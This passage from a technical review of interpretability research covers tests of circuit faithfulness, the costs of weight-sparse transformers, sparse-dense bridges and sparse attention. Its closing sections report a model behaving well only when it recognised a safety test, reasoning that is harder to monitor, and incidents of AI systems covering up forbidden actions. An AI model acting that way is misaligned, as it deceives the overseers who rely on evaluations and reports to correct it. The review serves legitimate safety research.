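They also showed that removing a circuit from the full model ruins its performance on the task, which is a useful check for missing parts. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) applies a similar check to circuits for 16 prompts in the style of children's stories. Circuits of 20 neurons reproduced the model's probability for the right word almost exactly on average. Removing a circuit typically cut that probability to 12 percent of its original value, but for some prompts much of it remained, which suggests that other pathways supported the same word.

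However, removing nodes tests whether they matter, not what they do. The value nodes in the pronoun circuit probably matter in the full model too, so removing them should hurt performance, but this would not reveal that the circuit has the wrong attention pattern.

Gao and colleagues defend mean ablation by arguing that unnatural activations should harm performance much more often than they help. That is plausible for randomly chosen nodes, but pruning searches for a set of nodes whose removal leaves the loss low, so it can pick out the rare cases where unnatural activations help. Another commenter on Drori's post points out that someone who can remove many nodes from a large network can choose important ones whose effects cancel.

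Drori expects attribution graphs to be more faithful because researchers don't prune them by directly optimizing the model's loss, but says that someone should check. The same reasoning would favour the neuron circuits of Arora and colleagues, who rank neurons by attribution and then test them. However, the commenter suspects that recent work on neurons has this problem too.

### Random and adversarial ablation

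The commenter proposes the same remedy VPD uses, which is to remove a selection of the nodes outside the circuit rather than all of them at once. The selection can be random (stochastic ablation), or we can use an optimizer to search for the one that raises the loss most (adversarial ablation). A faithful circuit should keep working whichever other nodes are present.

This test addresses several of the loopholes together. If a node works in the circuit only because one of its inputs is missing, restoring that input breaks the circuit. If the circuit depends on a short residual stream, restoring other nodes makes the stream longer, so the divisors need no separate correction. But the test might still accept a circuit that uses the wrong pronoun rule. Both rules give the same answer on the mixed prompts, so restoring the nodes behind the right rule wouldn't necessarily make the circuit perform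 worse.

A small circuit can keep working under random ablations but fail under ablations chosen to do the most damage. Using random ablations, Bushnaq and colleagues found 14 pieces of their model that predict "her" after `The princess lost`. When they then searched for the most damaging ablation, the probability of "her" fell below 0.0005. The graph they found using this adversarial ablation is more faithful, but it has 150 pieces and is much harder to read. They didn't try to explain it completely.

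Another reason for such a strict test is to combine explanations of single prompts into an account of the whole model. Suppose we invented a separate set of weights for each prompt that reproduced the model's output on that prompt alone. Each explanation would be perfect, but together they would amount to a lookup table, and we would learn nothing about the model from them. The strict test rules this out by requiring that the weights for one prompt not disturb the output on another. If that requirement is met, we can combine the parts needed for two prompts and they will still work on both.

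A test can also be too strict, because an optimizer with enough freedom can combine random interference from unused parts of the network to break a circuit that most people would consider correct. To limit this, the commenter's group makes the optimizer use one selection for a whole batch of prompts instead of a new one for each. Bushnaq and colleagues say they have no fully satisfying answer to how much robustness is enough. They suggest requiring robustness to the ablations people would realistically carry out, on the inputs they care about.

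### Causal scrubbing

Ablations test which nodes a circuit needs, but not the meanings we give them. In *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*, Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues present a method that tests both. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* applies it to induction in a small language model and to a model that checks whether parentheses balance. The method has two rules:

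1. If we say that two values of a node mean the same thing, swapping one for the other must not change the model's performance.
2. If we say that a node is irrelevant, we must be able to replace its value with one it takes on any other text.

We claim that channel 460 in the string-closing circuit carries the type of quotation mark. To test this on a prompt with a double mark, we would replace the channel's value with its value from any other prompt with a double mark, and give every node outside the circuit a value from unrelated text. If the claim is right, the model should still choose `")`.

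Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their circuits meet the first rule on only some tasks. In early experiments, the second rule was much harder to satisfy than mean ablation. Random variation adds up when there are many nodes. Suppose 10,000 outside nodes each shift the difference between two logits by 0.02 in a random direction. The total shift is then typically 0.02 × √10,000 = 2, enough to change many answers. Mean ablation removes this variation by setting the nodes to their averages.

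Opinions differ on whether failing causal scrubbing should count against a circuit. Drori thinks the test is on the right track but possibly too strict. A commenter on *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* largely disagrees, arguing that if we claim only certain information matters, we predict that swapping everything else won't affect the average result, and if it does, the claim was wrong. This argument is persuasive when someone claims that a circuit is complete. Someone who claims only to have found the most important part makes a weaker prediction, and the test should allow for that.

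Causal scrubbing can also accept false explanations. *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* gives an example where the right answer is 1 if exactly one of two input bits is 1. A bad model always outputs the first bit, so it is wrong half of the time. Suppose we claim that it outputs the second bit. The test keeps the second bit and replaces the first at random. This raises the loss on some inputs and lowers it on others, but the model is still wrong half of the time, so the average loss is the same and the false claim passes.

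Cancellation is more likely when a model makes many errors, because random swaps then have more errors to correct. Looking at the loss on each input would have exposed the cancellation here. Causal scrubbing also can't distinguish two methods that always give the same result. If we say that part of a network sorts a list, the test doesn't show which sorting algorithm the part uses, and two algorithms that agree on the test inputs may differ on others. On a more favourable problem, the test compared 24 claims about the order in which a program adds four numbers, and the loss rose as the claims became more wrong.

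### Scores that prefer the worse circuit

Faithfulness scores help in choosing between circuits only if the more faithful circuit scores better. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) tested this on 1,680 outputs from four automatic circuit-finding methods across 14 tasks. It compared pairs of circuits of equal size to see whether the one with the better score also agreed more often with the full model on new prompts.

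When the removed parts took values from other prompts, the score favoured the worse circuit in 13 to 24 percent of pairs, depending on the method. For one method, using average values instead raised this error rate from 24 to 46 percent. For another method, on a different set of tasks, using zeros raised it from 8 to 52 percent, no better than chance. The standard for judging which circuit was worse also mostly used values from other prompts, which gives that choice an advantage. Even so, the result raises doubts about Drori's use of zeros and the original work's use of averages.

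Whether two models appear to use the same circuit can depend on similar choices. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, trained dense and weight-sparse models to predict the next step of short logical proofs, then compared the circuits of a dense model with those of a model in which three quarters of the weights were zero. The circuits' connections overlapped little, sometimes hardly more than by chance. Their attention heads overlapped much more, but only when a fixed rule broke ties between heads with equal scores. Breaking ties at random sharply reduced the overlap.

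Sheng and Fu support some of their conclusions more firmly by testing a specific prediction. The circuits for proofs that combine several rules contained components missing from the circuits for the single rules, so removing these components should harm only the combined proofs. When Sheng and Fu removed them from a sparse model, accuracy fell on the combined proofs and stayed largely the same on the simple ones.

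### Testing one weight at a time

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim's test looks for a short rule that describes where a single weight matters, without using task circuits. Because the test never removes many parts together, its success can't come from a combination of removals whose effects happen to cancel.

Suppose that removing a weight raises the loss by 0.0010 nats. If we put the weight back only on tokens where the rule applies, the loss is still 0.0001 nats too high, so the rule's recovery is 0.9. If we put it back only on the other tokens, the loss is 0.0008 nats too high, so the inverse is 0.2. The score is the smaller of 0.9 and 1 − 0.2, which is 0.8 and above the pass mark of 0.75. The rule "every token" would get a perfect score, with a recovery of 1 and an inverse of 0, even though it is useless as a description, so a rule may cover at most half of the tokens.

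The share of nonzero weights that pass depends on the text used for scoring:

| Model | Text used to write the rule | One new sample | Ten new samples (robust rate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse, Python code | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse, short stories | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense, short stories | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Dense, general text (Pythia-70M) | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The robust rate is the most trustworthy because it requires a weight's average score over ten samples to be reliably high. *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, a conference abstract on the same work, instead gives 17 to 35 percent for sparse models and 5 to 9 percent for dense ones, which match the rates from one new sample. The abstract of the full paper gives 12 to 31 percent for sparse models, which matches none of the columns.

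Stricter scoring widens the gap between sparse and dense models. Of the two story models, the sparse one's pass rate is 1.6 times the dense one's on the original text and 6.4 times on the robust measure. Much of the dense models' apparent success was therefore due to chance in which text was sampled. In the sparse models, 85 to 90 percent of the variation in scores between weights persisted across samples, compared with 47 percent in Pythia-70M. The absolute pass rates are less certain than the order of the four models, because using a different language model to write the rules changed the rates by up to about 30 percentage points but left the order the same.

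Single weights have much smaller effects in dense models than in sparse ones, which complicates the comparison. Removing one from a dense model rarely changes the loss by as much as 0.0001 nats, and no weight sampled from Pythia-70M had an effect that large. In the sparse models, weights above this level are the most likely to pass. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim find that sparse models also do better among weights with similar effects, but hardly any dense weights fall in the range where sparse models do best. Effects below 0.000001 nats are too close to measurement noise for the score to mean much.

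A dense model's computation could be understandable even if each weight has only a small effect. If 100 weights together perform a simple function, removing any one of them changes little, and a rule for any single weight is hard to confirm. The low rates are good evidence that individual weights are poor units for explaining dense models, but they don't show whether neurons or directions would be better.

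The comparison also may not isolate the effect of sparsity. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim describe the two story models as having the same architecture, but the only dense model that Drori lists has a residual stream of 128 dimensions, while the sparse ones have at least 1,024. The greater width could account for some of the difference, because it makes more units available for concepts to occupy separately.

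Most nonzero weights in the sparse models remain unexplained. A neuron in the sparse story model that responds to speech verbs such as "said" and "whispered" shows why this is hard to fix. It has 86 nonzero incoming weights. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim examined the 20 with the strongest effects and sorted them into five groups. Six weights activate the neuron on speech verbs, three suppress it on verbs such as "thought", one suppresses it on "would" and "could", seven respond to punctuation, and three have narrower triggers. Not all of the 20 reached the pass mark. The other 66 weights had effects too small to measure, so testing them one at a time can't reveal whether they matter together.

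## What sparsity costs, and ways to bring it to large models

Weight-sparse models need far too much compute to replace the models people use. Gao and colleagues estimate that theirs need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute to train and to run as dense models of similar capability, and think such models are unlikely ever to reach the frontier. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to explain dense models with the help of sparse ones, and for kinds of sparsity that need less compute and suit models of practical size.

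### Why multiplying by zero is expensive

In a network where 1 in 1,000 weights is nonzero, an ordinary matrix multiplication performs 999 multiplications by zero for every useful one. A program could skip the zeros, but the processors used to train language models do this inefficiently.

An H100, a common data-centre processor, does most of its arithmetic in tensor cores, which multiply whole blocks of numbers at once. The chip copies a contiguous block of a matrix into fast memory, and the tensor cores process blocks of up to 128 by 256. If 1 in 1,000 entries is nonzero, a block of that size has about 33 nonzero entries out of 32,768. Hardly any block is all zeros, so the chip has to fetch and multiply nearly every block.

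The H100's other arithmetic units can handle scattered numbers, but they manage only about 60 trillion operations per second, against 989 trillion for the tensor cores. Skipping zeros on the slower units could therefore be faster than using the tensor cores only if fewer than about 6 percent of the weights are nonzero. In practice, Gao and colleagues found that it was faster below 1 percent, which suggests that fetching scattered numbers slows the work by roughly another factor of six. By the same rough estimate, a matrix with 1 in 1,000 nonzero weights would run about ten times as fast as a dense matrix of the same size, even though it needs only a thousandth as many operations.

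Tensor cores also have a mode for matrices with at least two zeros in every group of four. It can at most double the speed, even when there are many more zeros, and the researchers generally gained less than that. Even a chip designed for sparse models would be at a disadvantage, because it would need separate wiring to carry each weight from memory to the right arithmetic circuit, taking up space that a dense chip can use for more arithmetic.

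Training has a further problem. Each weight matrix takes part in three multiplications of about the same size:

1. Compute the layer's output.
2. Pass the gradient back to the layer's input.
3. Compute the gradient of each weight.

The first two multiplications involve the sparse matrix, so they could skip its zeros. The third multiplies two dense matrices, and the training method needs the result for every weight, including those at zero, to decide which zero weights should become nonzero again. Even if the first two took no time, training would be at most three times as fast. The AdamW optimizer also stores two running averages for every weight, and training went worse when the researchers kept these averages for only the most important weights.

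Some of this extra compute is avoidable. For example, the method could go many training steps before reconsidering which weights to keep. Gao and colleagues think such problems are tractable, but they prioritized quick experiments over efficiency and didn't use their faster routines in training. The factor of 100 to 1,000 therefore applies to the current method, and better engineering could reduce it but not eliminate the gap.

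### Dead neurons and the limit on size

The sparse models also waste compute on dead neurons, which no longer contribute anything. Requiring each neuron to keep at least four nonzero weights made dead neurons rarer but predictions worse. Gao and colleagues are unsure whether they would use this rule again, because it may keep irrelevant neurons alive and make a random sample of neurons look less readable. They would rather find a better way to restart dead neurons.

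Keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights is a separate problem that faster chips wouldn't solve. Even GPT-2 small has more weights than that. Gao and colleagues expect complex behaviours in more capable models to have extremely large circuits, because the circuits are made of units as small as single neurons and channels. People might then need AI systems to make sense of them. The researchers also accept that capable models may perform complex tasks in ways that have no simple description.

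When a trained dense model already exists, methods such as the factoring approach of Yan and colleagues can produce sparse networks up to the present size limit with less compute. They don't show whether a larger sparse network would still be readable.

### Bridges between a sparse and a dense model

If sparse models can't replace dense ones, they might still help to explain them. For this, Gao and colleagues train a sparse model alongside an existing dense model and connect the two with bridges, which translate the activations of one into those of the other. The procedure has four parts:

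1. Place a bridge before every attention layer and every MLP layer. Its encoder converts the dense model's residual stream into the sparse model's, and its decoder converts it back. The encoder is a matrix followed by a function that keeps only the largest entries, while the decoder is just a matrix.
2. Run both models on the same text and penalize the difference between each converted stream and the real one.
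3. Run hybrids, which start in one model, cross a bridge and finish in the other. Penalize any difference between their predictions and those of the dense model.
4. Keep training the sparse model to predict the next token as well.

Let h_i^d and h_i^s be the dense and sparse streams at point i, f_i the encoder and g_i the decoder. The penalty in part 2 is

Σ_i [NMSE(f_i(h_i^d), h_i^s) + NMSE(g_i(h_i^s), h_i^d)]

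where NMSE is the mean squared error, normalized for the size of the activations. For part 3, let y^d be the dense model's prediction, and let S_i and D_i stand for everything the sparse and dense models do from point i onward. The penalty is

Σ_i [KL(y^d, S_i(f_i(h_i^d))) + KL(y^d, D_i(g_i(h_i^s)))]

The hybrids matter because a conversion can be accurate on average and still lose information that the next layer uses. Suppose the signal for the type of quotation mark makes up 0.1 percent of the variation in the stream. A bridge that dropped this signal and copied everything else would have an error of only 0.001, but a hybrid using that bridge could no longer predict the right mark.

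Ideally, we could switch between the two models at any layer, as often as we liked. In a model with four attention and four MLP layers, each layer can come from either model, which gives 2⁸ = 256 combinations. Training uses only the few that switch models once, as an approximation to the full set.

### Two steering experiments

Gao and colleagues used bridges to change the behaviour of a dense model with four layers. They pruned the sparse model to find the circuit for a task, then chose one channel by hand that seemed to matter for the task and to represent a recognizable property. Next, they worked out how this channel's activation would differ if the property were different, and converted the difference into a change to the dense model:

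change at token t = s · (a′_t − a_t) · v

Here a_t is the channel's activation on the actual prompt, a′_t is its activation on the alternative prompt, and v is the channel's row of the decoder, rescaled because the two models' streams differ in typical size. The strength s runs from 0 (no change) to 1 (the full difference).

The first experiment used the quotation-mark task. The chosen channel, at the input to the sparse model's last attention layer, encodes whether the opening mark is single or double. The prompt contained a double mark, and the researchers shifted the channel toward its value for a single mark. The dense model's probability of closing the string with a single mark rose steeply.

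In the second experiment, the model had to continue `while True` with a colon and `return True` with a new line. The researchers trained another sparse model for the same dense one and found a channel at the input to its last MLP layer that is strongly negative throughout lines beginning with `if`, `while` or `except`, all of which should end in a colon. They gave the dense model code ending in `return True` and shifted the channel toward its value for `while True`. The probability of a colon rose, but less steeply than in the first experiment. Gao and colleagues interpret this as a partial edit of what the dense model represents about the line. The rest of that information may lie in directions the channel doesn't capture.

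Both experiments show that a direction found through the sparse model has the expected effect in the dense one. This is weaker evidence than it may seem, because any dense model that can do the quotation-mark task must represent the difference between the two marks somehow, and a decoder trained to reconstruct the model's stream is likely to capture that difference. We could also get a direction without the sparse model, by subtracting the dense model's activations on one prompt from those on the other. Comparing the two directions would show what the bridge adds.

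### What would show a shared mechanism

Two models share a mechanism if they go through the same intermediate steps and compute them in the same way. Bridges encourage the models to have the same intermediate steps by aligning their residual streams before every layer. They don't align the computations inside a layer, so the dense model could use a hundred neurons to produce the same update that the sparse model produces with two. The dense model may also have backup heads that the sparse model lacks.

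A stronger test would track the effects of an intervention through the whole circuit. In the string-closing circuit, for example, the signal for the presence of a mark controls where a later head attends, while the signal for its type controls what the head copies. If the dense model works the same way, changing its version of the first signal should shift attention away from the opening mark, and changing its version of the second should reverse the answer without changing attention. These two effects can't be distinguished in a steering experiment that records only the answer.

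Another test would use combinations of layers that training didn't cover. If the two models take the same steps, alternating between them at every layer should still give good predictions. We could also look for mistakes that follow from the sparse model's mechanism, such as failing to close long nested lists, and check whether the dense model makes them under the same conditions.

Gao and colleagues offer some broader evidence that sparse and dense models are similar. Tokens that are hard for sparse models to predict also tend to be hard for dense ones, and the correlation is about as strong as between two dense models that started from different random weights. But some tokens are hard to predict by any method, so models with quite different mechanisms could show the same correlation.

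Bridges also don't avoid the extra compute. A sparse model that reproduced everything a frontier model does would have to be about as capable, so it would need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as the frontier model.

### Removing attention links after training

Making only the attention pattern sparse, starting from a trained model, takes far less compute. Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025) do this by fine-tuning in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*. They illustrate the aim with small models that add two-digit numbers. An ordinary model spread information about each digit over all positions. In a model trained with a penalty on attention links, each digit of the answer attended to the two digits it depends on, and then to the carry only if there was one.

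Ordinary attention can't remove links completely, because softmax gives every earlier token a positive fraction, however small. Draye and colleagues therefore add a gate to each link. For a query q_i at token i and a key k_j and value v_j at token j,

A_ij = 1 with probability σ(q_i · k_j), and 0 otherwise

output_i = Σ_j A_ij · softmax_j(q_i · k_j / √d) · v_j

where d is the length of a key and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). A dot product of 5 opens the gate 99.3 percent of the time, and one of −5 opens it 0.7 percent of the time. The random choice has no useful gradient, so training uses a standard smooth approximation to it.

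The fractions that pass the gates don't have to add up to one, so a head can take in nothing. Softmax depends only on the differences between scores, but the gates depend on their level, so lowering all of a head's scores equally would close its gates without changing the softmax fractions. Ordinary heads, whose fractions must add up to one, often direct unneeded attention to the first token. In the fine-tuned GPT-2, this pattern remained in the first three layers and almost disappeared in the later ones.

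Training minimizes the expected number of open gates, provided that the prediction loss CE stays at or below a target τ:

minimize Σ_layers Σ_ij σ(q_i · k_j), subject to CE ≤ τ

In practice, the researchers adjust the model's weights θ and a multiplier λ in turn:

max over λ > 0, min over θ, of [Σ_layers Σ_ij σ(q_i · k_j) + λ(CE − τ)]

λ rises when the loss is above the target, so training concentrates on prediction, and falls when the loss is below it, so training closes more gates. The researchers don't have to choose how many links each head should keep. A simpler method that keeps the k strongest links for every token would have to give each head the same number, and even one link per token would be more than the fine-tuned GPT-2 uses.

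| | GPT-2 small | OLMo-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Original loss (nats) | 3.48 | 2.25 |
| Target loss (nats) | 3.50 | 2.29 |
| Attention links kept | 0.22% | 0.44% |
| Length of training sequences (tokens) | 64 | 512 |
| Training time on one H100 | 7 days | 14 days |

OLMo-7B is an open model with about 7 billion weights. Both models ended within 0.01 nats of their targets, so they lost very little accuracy. The sparse OLMo also largely kept its scores on standard benchmarks.

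The two models' percentages are closer than the numbers of links they represent. A token halfway through a 64-token sequence can attend to about 32 tokens, while one halfway through a 512-token sequence can attend to about 256. If the percentages are shares of only the links a model could use, each head in GPT-2 keeps about one link for every 14 tokens, while each head in OLMo keeps slightly more than one per token.

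The training sequences are also very short by current standards. In a preliminary check, Draye and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama model with a billion weights on sequences of up to 8,192 tokens. The model kept about 0.4 percent of its links. It found information hidden in long texts about as often as a dense version did, with accuracies of 0.919 and 0.922 on two tests, against 0.918 and 0.925 for the dense version. This suggests the method can work on longer texts. But 0.4 percent of the links in a sequence that long is about 16 per token in each head, so the attention patterns would be harder to read than in GPT-2.

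The circuits for particular tasks also became smaller. The researchers counted the attention heads and links needed to preserve 90 percent of a model's preference for the right answer. Across tasks such as indirect object identification, the sparse models needed 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5.4 to 97 times fewer links, so the often quoted figure of 100 times fewer links is the best case. Part of the reduction in links is automatic, because more than 99 percent of them are gone before the search begins, so the reduction in heads is more informative. On one copying task, GPT-2 needed 61 heads before fine-tuning and 9 afterwards, and those 9 showed the pattern of induction heads more clearly.

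Sparse attention also fills some of the gap that attribution graphs leave because they hold attention fixed. For the prompt "The opposite of 'large' is", Draye and colleagues asked which heads connect the features for "large" to the logit of "small". Five heads accounted for 80 percent of the connection in the sparse GPT-2, compared with more than forty in the original. Links with a closed gate contribute exactly zero, so they did not need testing, and analysing a graph took minutes instead of hours.

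The method leaves all the weight matrices dense, including those in the MLP layers, so we may learn that the model took the answer from the word "large" without learning how it turned "large" into "small".

The explanation also describes the fine-tuned model rather than the original. On two tasks, the most important heads in the sparse and original versions of GPT-2 overlapped by 40 to 50 percent. The individual links overlapped by only 5 to 10 percent, compared with 2 to 5 percent for heads matched at random. Draye and colleagues don't consider this a failure, because they want to reorganize the computation rather than preserve it. But it is a serious limitation for someone who has to explain an answer the original model gave. A developer could avoid the problem by deploying the sparse version, which is realistic here because its predictions are nearly as good and its attention runs only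 slightly slower.

### Sparsity in whole blocks

Mixture-of-experts models skip weights in large blocks, which suits the hardware much better than scattered zeros. The tensor cores perform an ordinary dense multiplication inside each selected expert, and the model doesn't have to load or multiply the experts that the router leaves out. Developers already use this design to save compute, so any gain in readability would require little or no extra compute.

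Such a gain is plausible. Gao and colleagues found that weight sparsity let their models have more active units without these becoming polysemantic. They suggest that expert sparsity could likewise allow more nonzero weights without superposition in the computation, because no token uses all of them. Suppose one expert handles Python and another handles cooking. Their neurons can't interfere with each other on a token that passes through only one of the two experts. The argument holds only if experts specialize by subject or function. If the router spreads similar tokens over many experts, each expert still has to handle a bit of everything.

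The evidence that experts are easier to interpret is mixed. Goodfire's accurate neuron descriptions came from a mixture-of-experts model, but we can't tell from them how much the experts contributed. In two other models, inneratom-ai traced much of the neurons' apparent selectivity to the router. Knowing which expert processed a token is useful, but part of the explanation then lies in the router instead of the neurons.

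Routing also makes attribution harder in one respect, because an early component can affect the answer by changing which experts the router selects. A tiny change in a router score can replace one expert with another. A gradient misses this because it measures only the effect of small changes within the selected experts. An ablation that changes the selection tests a different set of weights from the one that produced the answer.

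Gao and colleagues propose combining the two kinds of sparsity in future work. If each token used one in 32 experts, and each expert had sparse weights, the MLP layers would need about a thirty-second of the arithmetic, even without skipping zero weights. Draye and colleagues also suggest combining sparse attention with interpretable experts.

### Is a full explanation worth the price?

One use Gao and colleagues see for sparse models is to build a series of interpretable models up to the level of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, and study them as biologists study simple organisms. If sparse and dense models of all sizes share common circuit patterns, researchers would know what to look for in frontier models. They could also use bridges to compare sparse and dense models and study superposition and interference weights. At the current ratio, the largest sparse model in the series would take 100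 to 1,000 times as much compute as a dense model of GPT-3's level.

The other use is to explain only a narrow but important behaviour, such as deception, refusal or the pursuit of goals, by training a bridged sparse model only on text relevant to it. The result might support a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. This would take less compute, but the result would depend heavily on the choice of text. Like many of Drori's pronoun circuits, a sparse model of deception could follow a rule that works only on the chosen text, and miss deception that takes an unfamiliar form. Training on hybrids should help, because the sparse model has to work with the dense model's activations, but that requirement applies only to the training text.

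Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) report in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that Google DeepMind's interpretability team had already given up the goal of complete explanations in favour of problems where they can measure progress on a concrete task. They acknowledge some progress on models that are interpretable by design, but see no signs that the techniques will become efficient enough for frontier models. They also cite the difficulties posed by superposition, self-repair, the persistent errors of sparse autoencoders, and the growing complexity of models that use tools and work over many steps. They want most of their work to be useful within about ten years, and particularly value results within two to five, in case very capable AI arrives soon.

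Their main example is a safety test of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The measured rate of misaligned behaviour had fallen to zero, but the model had become better at recognizing tests and behaved well when it noticed one. Researchers at Anthropic subtracted a direction associated with this recognition from the model's activations, and the rate rose to about 8 percent. They found the direction by comparing a single pair of prompts, and it worked at least as well as directions from sparse autoencoders, so they were able to correct a misleading result with a very incomplete understanding of the model.

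Anthropic's own team followed a year later. Lindsey says it now favours work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that models' written reasoning is becoming a less reliable guide to what they do. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Another reason is the need to investigate real incidents, including attacks by AI systems on real computers and attempts to cover up forbidden actions. Both make it more important to look inside models, but with methods that already work on the largest ones.

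Nanda and colleagues say they don't rule out that full attribution could succeed with more time and investment, and they call it one bet among several. A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* objects that planning research around its expected impact steers people away from major discoveries, since Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how their theories would be used. Another commenter replies that the vast majority of progress comes from modest, incremental work.

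The disagreement depends partly on what researchers want to establish. They can show that a model represents being tested by finding that representation and using it to change the model's behaviour. To rule out every other cause of deception, they would have to account for everything in the model that could produce it, which partial methods can't do, however well they perform on individual problems. A sparse model could in principle make this possible, but only if its circuits are faithful and its explanation carries over to the model in use.

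Nanda and colleagues argue that ambitious methods should face the same practical tests as simple ones. In one existing test, some researchers train a hidden goal into a model and others try to discover it. If one team had a bridged sparse model and another had only simple tools, with the same total compute for each, the results would show whether the sparse model's extra detail helps find something the simple tools miss.
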